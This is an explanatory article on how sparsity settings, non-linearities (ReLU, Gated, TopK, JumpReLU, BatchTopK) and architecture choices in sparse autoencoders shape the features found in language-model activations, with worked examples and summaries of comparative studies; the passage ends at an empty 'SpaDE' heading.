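# Choosing the sparsity, non-linearity and architecture of sparse autoencoders, and what the choices do to the features

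## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and which settings must be chosen?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers must choose several settings before training an SAE, including the number of directions and how many can be active at once. They disagree about how much these choices determine what the SAE appears to reveal.

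### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

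In layers that apply a non-linear function to each entry of the vector separately, researchers call the entries neurons. Some neurons can be interpreted individually because they respond to one recognisable thing, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a single-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

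The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A feature here is a concept or variable that the language model itself represents. The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction, so an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates some interference, where one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

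*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case of superposition, in which two on/off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present and a negative h means the second is, so the readout fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. The expected squared error over both features is then 0.0002, against 0.01 for a network that stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. A purely linear readout does far worse, because it never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Storing two features in one number therefore requires features that are seldom active and a non-linear step to read them back.

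Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training produces such arrangements. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

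A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular axes, rotating them by 45 degrees makes two neurons each respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain why with an example in which four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each predict a different next token, and the network has one on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only on A, the other three tokens remain equally likely three-quarters of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on A or B, two tokens always remain possible and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so mixing features gives better predictions. The team stopped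 trying to build networks without polysemantic neurons and began decomposing the activations of ordinary networks instead.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If features are sparse and lie along directions, then one might find them by searching for a set of directions from which a few at a time can rebuild every activation vector. An SAE carries out that search in two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is:

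z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation vector, a list of d numbers. The SAE first subtracts b_pre, a learned offset of the same length. It then multiplies the result by the encoder matrix W_enc, which has n rows, and adds a second learned offset, b_enc, of length n. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result is z, a list of n numbers, most of which should be zero. Each of the n hidden units is a latent, and its entry in z is its activation. The decoder matrix W_dec has n columns of length d, and column i is the direction that latent i adds to the output. The columns together form the dictionary, and n is its width, which is normally larger than d. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the offset b_pre.

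Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to lower this loss, averaged over a very large sample of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one; its average over the data is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher picks. The researcher wants to limit L0, the average number of latents active per token, but a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training, so the loss penalizes the sum of the activations instead. An SAE could lower this penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking its activations and lengthening its dictionary columns to match. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both prevent this by fixing the length of every column at one.

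Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for the same problem but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also reasoned that a stronger method might recover information from the activations that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

The loss doesn't measure whether a latent is meaningful or how it affects the language model's output. Researchers hope that a sparse reconstruction will also be intelligible, but training doesn't guarantee it.

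### From sparse coding to language models

Olshausen and Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s while studying vision and the statistics of natural images, where any one picture contains few of the many things a picture could contain. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the autoencoder form to Coates and Ng in 2011 and to Makhzani and Frey in 2014, whose networks learned recognisable elements such as edges when trained directly on images. Other researchers applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

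In September 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested dictionary learning as one possible way to resolve superposition. Several groups began working on it within months, and Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, say that interim reports from outside the company helped them settle on the sparse autoencoder while they were still considering alternatives. The two studies that established the method appeared in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues found latents easier to describe than neurons or directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Bricken and colleagues found a similar gain over neurons in their one-layer model. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, date the move to large commercial models to 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

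### Four senses of explanatory content

A sparse autoencoder's latent could be called explanatory because people can describe it, because it matches a feature the language model represents, because it plays a part in the model's computation, or because it helps with some task. Whether a sparse autoencoder succeeds depends on which of these we want, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

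In Bricken and colleagues' study, one latent responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. People can therefore describe the latent with some confidence. It is harder to establish whether the language model has a matching feature, because an SAE could pick up a pattern in the text that affects the activations but that the model doesn't treat as a unit. The researchers trained a second transformer from a different random seed, trained an SAE on its activations, and found a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first. This is encouraging, but both transformers were trained on the same corpus, so the agreement might still come from the text. The researchers had better evidence that the latent plays a part in the model's computation, because the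 model got worse at predicting Arabic characters when they subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation vector.

The senses come apart in both directions. A network might represent something that nobody can describe; Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding model that relies on a chemical structure unknown to chemists. And a fluent description may correspond to little in the network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports tests of machine-written explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, first by checking when each neuron fired and then by intervening on it. Even the explanations given with most confidence had high error rates and little causal effect. (These were neurons and not SAE latents, but the same style of description later became standard for latents.)

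Peng and colleagues review evaluations in which SAEs do worse than simple baselines at detecting a concept named in advance or steering a model towards it. They argue that SAEs do better at discovering concepts nobody had specified, such as what predicts engagement with news headlines. A finding like this is about headlines, so an SAE latent can be useful for it even if the language model doesn't compute anything with that latent.

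Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from "some decoder can detect this feature" to "an account in terms of features predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". The four senses are coarser, but they are enough to separate the questions that different experiments answer.

Many papers use two measures, the automated interpretability score and sparse probing. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first for neurons. A language model writes a description of a latent from passages where the latent fires, then uses the description to predict where it will fire in other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Sparse probing tests whether a known concept can be predicted from one or a few latents. Researchers label texts for the concept and fit a small classifier whose only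 inputs are those latents. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 classification tasks, using one latent at a time and recording the best result for each task.

The first measure tests how well a latent can be described. For scale, the first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The second tests whether latents match known concepts, but a probe can only find concepts someone thought to list, and Gao and colleagues concede that the measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Neither measure involves an intervention, so neither can show that the language model uses the latent.

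### The settings

Some of the choices appear in the equations, and others concern how training runs. A latent is called dead when it has stopped activating on any input over a long stretch of data, which leaves part of the dictionary unused.

| Setting | What it fixes | Bricken and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width (n) | Number of latents | 512 to 131,072 | Up to 16 million |
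| Sparsity | L0, the latents active per token | Indirectly, through λ | Directly, as a number k |
| Non-linearity | Which latents fire, and how strongly | ReLU | Mainly TopK, which keeps the k largest activations |
| Training objective | The quantity that training lowers | Squared error plus L1 penalty | Squared error plus a term against dead latents |
| Learning rate | Size of each training step | Lower rates did better, given enough steps | Tuned on small SAEs, then extrapolated |
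| Training data | Number of activation vectors | 8 billion | 40 billion for the largest SAE |
| Layer read | Which activations the SAE rebuilds | The neurons of a one-layer model | Five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 |

The debate over what the latents mean is mostly about the settings in the first four rows: width, L0, non-linearity and objective. The other three, amount of data, learning rate and layer, are more a matter of good training practice, but they also affect the latents. Bricken and colleagues thought that more data made their latents "sharper" and easier to interpret, and that lower learning rates produced more latents that looked real. Gao and colleagues picked a layer near the end of the network because it should hold many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. An SAE trained on a different layer has different activations to reconstruct, so a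 comparison of two non-linearities means little unless these three settings are the same or tuned separately for each.

The sparsity ratio is L0 divided by width. If a sparse autoencoder has 32,768 latents, a width at which Gao and colleagues compared several non-linearities, and 32 are active on a typical token, the ratio is 32/32,768, or about 0.1%. The average latent then fires on about one token in a thousand, but individual latents can fire at very different rates. In one of Bricken and colleagues' runs, the latents fell into two clusters, one firing on roughly 1 token in 100,000 and the other on roughly 1 in 10 million. They report anecdotally that, across their runs, almost all the latents in the more active cluster were interpretable and almost none in the rarer one were.

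Researchers usually quote L0 instead of the ratio of L0 to width because L0 is the number of terms in the sum, and so the number of latents someone has to look up to account for one token. Doubling the width to 65,536 while keeping 32 latents active halves the ratio, but each token still takes 32 latents to explain. If a language model does combine a definite number of features on a token, that number depends on the model and the text, not on the size of the dictionary. Comparing L0 with d, the dimension of the activation vector, is more informative. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches d, because d independent directions are enough to rebuild any activation vector, whatever the directions mean.

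## How do the non-linearities differ?

Before an SAE sets anything to zero, its encoder computes one number for each latent. This number is the latent's pre-activation, written u_i here:

u = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

The non-linearity turns pre-activations into activations, so it determines which latents are active on a token. Researchers have mostly used five: ReLU with an L1 penalty, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. ReLU came first, and researchers introduced each of the others to try to fix a fault in earlier ones.

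### ReLU with an L1 penalty

z_i = max(u_i, 0)

ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation as it is, and the gradient also passes through unchanged. No gradient passes through a latent when its pre-activation is negative, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token stops learning. This is one way that latents die.

The loss contains no target for L0, so the researcher picks the penalty weight λ, trains the SAE and then counts the active latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal research notes, includes a table of the L0 that each λ produced in SAEs with 131,072 latents. Some of these SAEs were trained on activations from an MLP (multilayer perceptron, the block of a transformer layer that contains the neurons), and others on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

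| λ | L0, one-layer model, MLP | L0, four-layer model, MLP | L0, four-layer model, residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 264 | 82 |
| 5 | 39 | 70 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 9 |

Raising λ from 5 to 10 cut L0 by about half in the one-layer model, by 62% in the four-layer model's MLP and by 74% in its residual stream. A researcher who wants 30 active latents therefore has to search for λ again at each site. L0 can also vary at a single site. Anthropic describes cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents lowered L0 by 30% but changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1%.

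The same notes describe the team's 2024 training recipe, which lets the lengths of the dictionary columns vary instead of fixing them at one. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column, so the SAE still can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening columns to match. The team thought this was its most important change. It also rescaled the activation vectors to a standard average length, so that a given λ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes, and raised λ from zero over the first 5% of training. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The notes list shrinkage as a remaining problem.

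Shrinkage follows directly from the L1 penalty. Suppose that one feature is present with strength m, that one latent has exactly the right direction, and that no other latent overlaps with it. The best activation a is the one that minimises

(m − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(m − a) + λ, which is zero at a = m − λ/2. If m is smaller than λ/2, the best permitted value is a = 0. With λ = 0.5, a feature of strength 3.0 is reduced to 2.75, one of strength 1.2 to 0.95, and one of strength 0.2 to 0. Every feature that stays active loses λ/2, so weaker features lose a larger fraction of their strength.

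Wright and Sharkey (2024) measured this shrinkage in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each of Pythia-70M's six layers. The reconstructed vectors were 84% to 89% as long as the originals in the first five layers and about the same length in the last. The researchers then froze each encoder, so that the same latents would fire on the same tokens, and trained the decoder and a scaling factor per latent without the sparsity penalty. This fine-tuning reduced the reconstruction error by 9% on average. Replacing the original vectors with an SAE's output also makes the language model worse at predicting text, and the fine-tuning reversed only 24% of that decline.

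In the layer they analysed most closely, fine-tuning scaled up frequent latents more than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79 between the scaling and the logarithm of frequency. This departs from the derivation, in which a feature's frequency drops out of the calculation.

Another problem with ReLU is that its cut-off is fixed at zero, so reducing false positives increases shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy case. A latent's pre-activation might be around 3.0 when its feature is present and, because other features interfere, around 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU passes the 0.3 through as a false positive. Lowering the latent's offset in b_enc by 0.3 removes the false positive but also reduces the 3.0 to 2.7.

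### Gated

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that a ReLU encoder does two jobs at once. It detects which features are present and it estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty is needed for detection, but it biases the estimate of strength. Their Gated SAE therefore computes a gate value g and a magnitude r separately:

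g = W_gate(x − b_pre) + b_gate

r = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_pre) + b_mag)

z_i = r_i if g_i > 0, otherwise 0

The penalty applies only to the gate. This creates a difficulty for training, because a switch between on and off has a slope of zero on either side of the jump, so no gradient from the reconstruction reaches W_gate. The loss gets around this with an extra term:

L = ‖x − x̂(z)‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(g))‖²

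The last term runs the positive gate values through a frozen copy of the decoder and measures how well they rebuild x on their own. This trains the gate to turn on latents that help the reconstruction. Without it, the gate would receive only the penalty's gradient, which pushes every gate value down. The penalty still shrinks the gate values, but this does little harm because their size doesn't affect the output.

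Running the decoder twice adds about 50% to the compute for each training step. Each row of W_mag is a rescaled copy of the matching row of W_gate, which avoids doubling the encoder as well. This weight sharing makes a Gated SAE mathematically equivalent to a single encoder with a separate threshold for each latent, which is the JumpReLU form described below. On the neurons of a one-layer model, the vectors reconstructed by Gated SAEs had almost no bias in length, whereas those from ReLU SAEs were too short and became shorter as λ rose. L0 still depends on λ, so λ still has to be tuned.

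### TopK

Gao and colleagues removed the search by making L0 a setting. TopK, which they took from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey, ranks a token's pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

TopK's main loss is the squared reconstruction error, with no penalty to shrink the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still gives this as TopK's advantage over L1 training. All the rules in this section are meant to keep only positive activations. AbsTopK, a later variant, ranks activations by absolute size, so it can also keep strongly negative ones.

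Gradients pass only through the k latents that survive the ranking, so a latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient that could revive it. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct what the live latents missed. With both measures, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

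They also tested for shrinkage directly by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then solving for the activations that gave the lowest error. In ReLU SAEs, this raised the activations on average, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and had no consistent direction. The corrected ReLU SAEs still reconstructed less well than the TopK ones, so the L1 penalty must also lead to a worse dictionary or a worse choice of latents. This agrees with the limited success of Wright and Sharkey's repair.

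TopK activates exactly k latents on every token, even a comma. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and said that they would ideally constrain the average number of active latents instead. Their SAEs also became tuned to the k used in training. Allowing slightly more latents afterwards lowered the error, but allowing many more raised it. They reduced this problem by training with two values of k at once (Multi-TopK).

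### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold θ_i, which training learns:

z_i = u_i if u_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

In the toy case above, a threshold of 1.0 removes the false positive of 0.3 and leaves the 3.0 untouched. The number of active latents can vary from token to token. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues combined this function with a penalty on the count itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

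where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents. The single-feature problem shows how this differs from L1. Keeping the latent now costs λ whatever its strength, and dropping it costs m² in error. The best solution keeps the feature at full strength when m is greater than √λ and drops it otherwise. With λ = 0.5 the cut-off is about 0.71, so features of strength 3.0 and 1.2 come out as 3.0 and 1.2, and the one of strength 0.2 disappears.

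The obstacle is again the gradient. On any one token, moving θ_i slightly changes nothing unless u_i happens to lie right at the threshold, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a higher threshold switches the latent off on the few tokens where u_i was only just above it. The slope of the average loss is

( E[ I_i | u_i = θ_i ] − λ ) · p_i(θ_i), with I_i = 2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂)

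Here p_i(θ_i) is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, and d_i is the latent's dictionary column. The bracket compares how much the borderline activations reduce reconstruction error with λ, the penalty for each active latent. If the reduction is greater than λ, training lowers the threshold so that more activations pass, and if it is smaller, training raises the threshold.

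To estimate this slope from a batch, the team used only the tokens whose pre-activation falls in a narrow window around the threshold. In code, they replaced the true slope of the jump with an artificial one inside the window, which is called a straight-through estimator. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The L0 penalty gives no gradient to the encoder and decoder matrices, so these are trained only to reconstruct, while the thresholds control sparsity.

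A researcher still has to tune λ to reach the desired L0. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues suggest replacing the penalty with λ(‖z‖₀ / L0_target − 1)², which is lowest when L0 equals a chosen target. This doesn't guarantee that L0 will reach the target. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar quadratic penalty on transcoders, which have the same encoder and decoder as SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. As L0 approached the target, the penalty weakened, the reconstruction term dominated the loss, and L0 stalled above the target at 452.

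### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) keeps TopK's direct control of L0 but lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. For a batch of n tokens, the SAE keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across the whole batch, so each token uses k latents on average. In the paper's experiments, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80. Many of the tokens that used the fewest latents were the marker that opens each text, where there is little to represent.

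Gradients pass only through the surviving latents, as in TopK, and the same auxiliary loss helps prevent dead latents. Setting L0 directly avoids a search for the right penalty weight. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues had to find penalty weights of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

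With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This is a problem after training, when somebody may want to analyse a single sentence. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches and use the average as one fixed threshold for all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs and treats the thresholded form as equivalent to the original.

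Replacing BatchTopK with fixed thresholds after training doesn't always preserve sparsity. Zhuo and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each latent, and their BatchTopK transcoder went from 360 active latents per token in training to 289 afterwards. They explain that batches in which a latent never fires are left out of the average used to set its threshold. The estimate therefore comes from batches where the latent was unusually active and ends up too high, especially for rare latents. A single shared threshold should be less affected, since every batch contributes to it. Anyone using BatchTopK can check for the problem by measuring L0 again after training.

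### Two tokens under each rule

Suppose an SAE has four latents. Token A has pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.8, −0.5) and token B has (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The JumpReLU thresholds are (1.0, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1), and k = 2 for both TopK and BatchTopK.

| Rule | Activations on token A | Activations on token B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | (3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| TopK | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0) |
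| BatchTopK | (3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | (3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0.2, 0) |

TopK keeps two latents for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight numbers (3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8), so A gets three latents and B gets one. JumpReLU also keeps three for A and one for B, but for B it keeps the third latent instead of the first, because the first latent's 0.9 is below its threshold of 1.0 and the third latent's 0.2 is above its threshold of 0.1. The fourth latent's 0.1 only equals its threshold, so it stays off. A Gated SAE with tied weights and the same thresholds would give the same result as JumpReLU.

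The best rule here depends on whether the 0.9 reflects a feature that is really present. If every positive pre-activation does, and the dictionary columns are perpendicular, we can measure what each rule loses by summing the squares of the positive pre-activations it discards. TopK loses 0.8² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.69, BatchTopK loses 0.14 with the same total number of latents, and JumpReLU loses 0.91. But if the first latent often reaches 0.9 through interference when its feature is absent, and this is such a case, then JumpReLU correctly discards a false positive, while BatchTopK assigns token B a feature that isn't there. JumpReLU can learn to treat the same pre-activation differently for different latents, whereas TopK and BatchTopK compare all latents on one scale.

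### The comparisons of 2024

Researchers usually compare non-linearities on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, which is the lowest reconstruction error reached at each L0. Many also put the reconstructed vectors back into the language model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token, which is called the downstream loss. Both measures assess how well an SAE reconstructs vectors, not whether its latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly, by having a direction for every possible vector, but would be uninteresting. In the studies below that also asked people to rate latents, the variants were rated about equally interpretable.

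The main head-to-head comparisons date from 2024 and are by now history, though later projects still rely on them.

| Study | Model | Width | L0 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues | Gemma-7B (also Pythia-2.8B and a one-layer model) | 131,072 for Gated, 50% more for ReLU | A range, set through λ | Gated needed about half as many active latents for similar downstream loss |
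| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 131,072 | A range, and 128 at varying width | TopK had lower downstream loss than the other rules tested, including ReLU and Gated |
| Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, three layers | 131,072 | A range including about 20, 75 and 150 | JumpReLU beat Gated, and equalled or slightly beat TopK |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK beat TopK and JumpReLU |
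| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK had the lowest error, but beat JumpReLU on downstream loss only at 16 |

ReLU with an L1 penalty does much worse than its successors, and separate teams found this on different models. The Gated result is especially convincing because the ReLU autoencoders had a bigger dictionary to offset the extra compute needed to train Gated ones. Gao and colleagues found that TopK's lead over ReLU grew with width.

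The differences among the successors are much smaller, and their order changes with the model and the measure. Each team also found that its own rule did best, and a team may well tune its own method more carefully than the alternatives. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues described JumpReLU as "a mild improvement". They found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, although these always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. They thought it plausible that Gated SAEs are already close to the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction possible without these latents, in which case part of JumpReLU's lead depends on having them.

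*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and uses JumpReLU because earlier work found it slightly better than Gated and TopK.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the JumpReLU recipe that the company had adopted by January of that year. It departs from the 2024 version in several ways. The artificial gradient at the jump reaches all the SAE's parameters, and not only the thresholds, so the encoder also learns from what happens near the cut-off. The recipe replaces the L0 penalty with

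λ_S Σ tanh(c · z_i · ‖d_i‖), with c = 4

The tanh function rises steeply near zero and levels off at one. For a column of length one, an activation of 0.1 receives 0.38 of the maximum penalty and an activation of 1.0 receives more than 0.999 of it. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active latents, but it still has a gradient. That gradient is almost zero for strong activations, so the penalty should cause little shrinkage except among weak ones.

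The other additions deal with dead latents. A small "pre-act loss" penalises latents that don't fire, which gives them a gradient. Anthropic also sets the initial encoder offsets so that roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, and raises λ_S from zero over all of training instead of the first few per cent. Anthropic found the pre-act loss "extremely helpful" but had not tested every choice separately, and the notes contain no frontier comparison with other rules.

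The results of Zhuo and colleagues show that much depends on the training recipe. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict the MLP outputs of all layers together, on Qwen3-8B-Base with 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers. L0 here is the number of active latents summed over all layers. JumpReLU left 32.2% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 452. TopK with ten latents per layer left 27.6% unexplained at an L0 of 360, and their own version, which can divide the 360 active latents among the layers in any way, left 27.1%. BatchTopK left 27.0% unexplained during training and 29.0% with its thresholds fixed, but part of that increase must come from the lower L0 of 289 with fixed thresholds.

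JumpReLU did clearly worse with more latents, the reverse of the result on Gemma 2 9B. The most likely reason is that 41% of its latents were dead, against about 3% for the TopK variants, whereas the 2024 study had found few dead latents with either rule. Zhuo and colleagues report that many latents die if L0 falls too quickly in training, and that avoiding this takes repeated runs to tune λ. This suggests that JumpReLU is easier to train badly, but it doesn't settle which rule is better for SAEs, because the comparison used transcoders and Zhuo and colleagues were promoting a form of TopK.

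Other recent work changes the function itself. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax, a function that produces exact zeros with a cut-off computed from the input, so that the number of active latents follows from the token and nobody has to choose k. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, let training find the shape of the function:

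z_i = C_out · max(0, P(u_i / C_in) / Q(u_i / C_in))

P and Q are polynomials of degree 9 and 8, and Q is never below one, so P/Q never divides by zero. All latents share the same curve, which adds only 20 numbers to the SAE. The curve is trained with ordinary gradients, without an artificial slope. The method starts from an existing SAE, fits the curve to its non-linearity, and then fine-tunes everything with an extra loss term that keeps L0 at its old value.

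Fine-tuning alone might lower the error, so they ran a control in which the curve stayed frozen while the encoder and decoder trained as before. These are the reconstruction errors, multiplied by 100, for SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M:

| Original SAE | L0 | Original error | Fine-tuned, curve frozen | Fine-tuned, curve trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | about 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
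| JumpReLU | about 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | about 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

The trainable curve accounts for nearly all of the improvement on ReLU, and there is little left to gain on the other two. When training started from ReLU, the curve developed a smooth jump near zero, much like the one JumpReLU has by design. This is good independent evidence that ReLU did worse because it lacked a jump.

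The reduction in error depends heavily on L0. For ReLU SAEs of this width, it grew from 25% at an L0 of about 40 to 63% at about 336. On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of about 51, it was only 3%. The 69% reduction on Gemma 2 2B came from an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 1,272. At that L0, a typical token activates too many latents for a person to look up.

Yin and colleagues checked interpretability in only one way. Classifiers that could use every latent in the dictionary recognised known concepts with 93.71% accuracy, compared with 93.69% for the original ReLU SAE. Such classifiers could score this well even if the individual latents had changed their meaning.

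## What does each architecture assume about the model's features?

Each SAE design restricts the regions in which a latent can fire, so two SAEs with different designs can reconstruct activation vectors equally well and still respond to different concepts. If a concept's activation vectors don't fit a region of the permitted shape, no single latent can match that concept, however long the SAE is trained. Several groups have identified the assumptions behind common designs and proposed alternatives with different assumptions.

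### Non-linearities as projections

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the common non-linearities are projections or can be built from them. A projection replaces a point with the nearest point in some permitted set. ReLU's set contains every list of numbers with no negative entries, and TopK's contains only those that also have at most k non-zero entries. Given the pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.8, −0.5), ReLU returns (3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0) and TopK with k = 2 returns (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and an on/off step, and the step is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

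Hindupur and colleagues look at each latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which it fires. A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the vector's entries, plus an offset, is above zero, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but leaves it flat. With either rule, a latent can be monosemantic only if a flat boundary separates its concept from everything else.

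A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its receptive field also depends on the other latents. Doubling the activation vector's distance from b_pre doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged. The receptive fields are therefore made up of pyramids with their tips at b_pre, and TopK can separate concepts by their direction from b_pre but not by their distance from it. TopK also assigns k latents to every token, which suits the data only if all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions.

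| Design | Where a latent fires | What must separate concepts | Dimensions per concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat cut | Can vary |
| TopK | Pyramids from a common point | Direction | The same for all |
| SpaDE (described below) | Near a learned point | Distance | Can vary |

BatchTopK with a fixed threshold has the same form as JumpReLU, so the first row should apply to it too.

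Real concepts probably violate both kinds of assumption. Hindupur and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and other work that found truth along a single direction. They also cite features that depend on the vector's magnitude, so direction alone can't distinguish them.

### SpaDE

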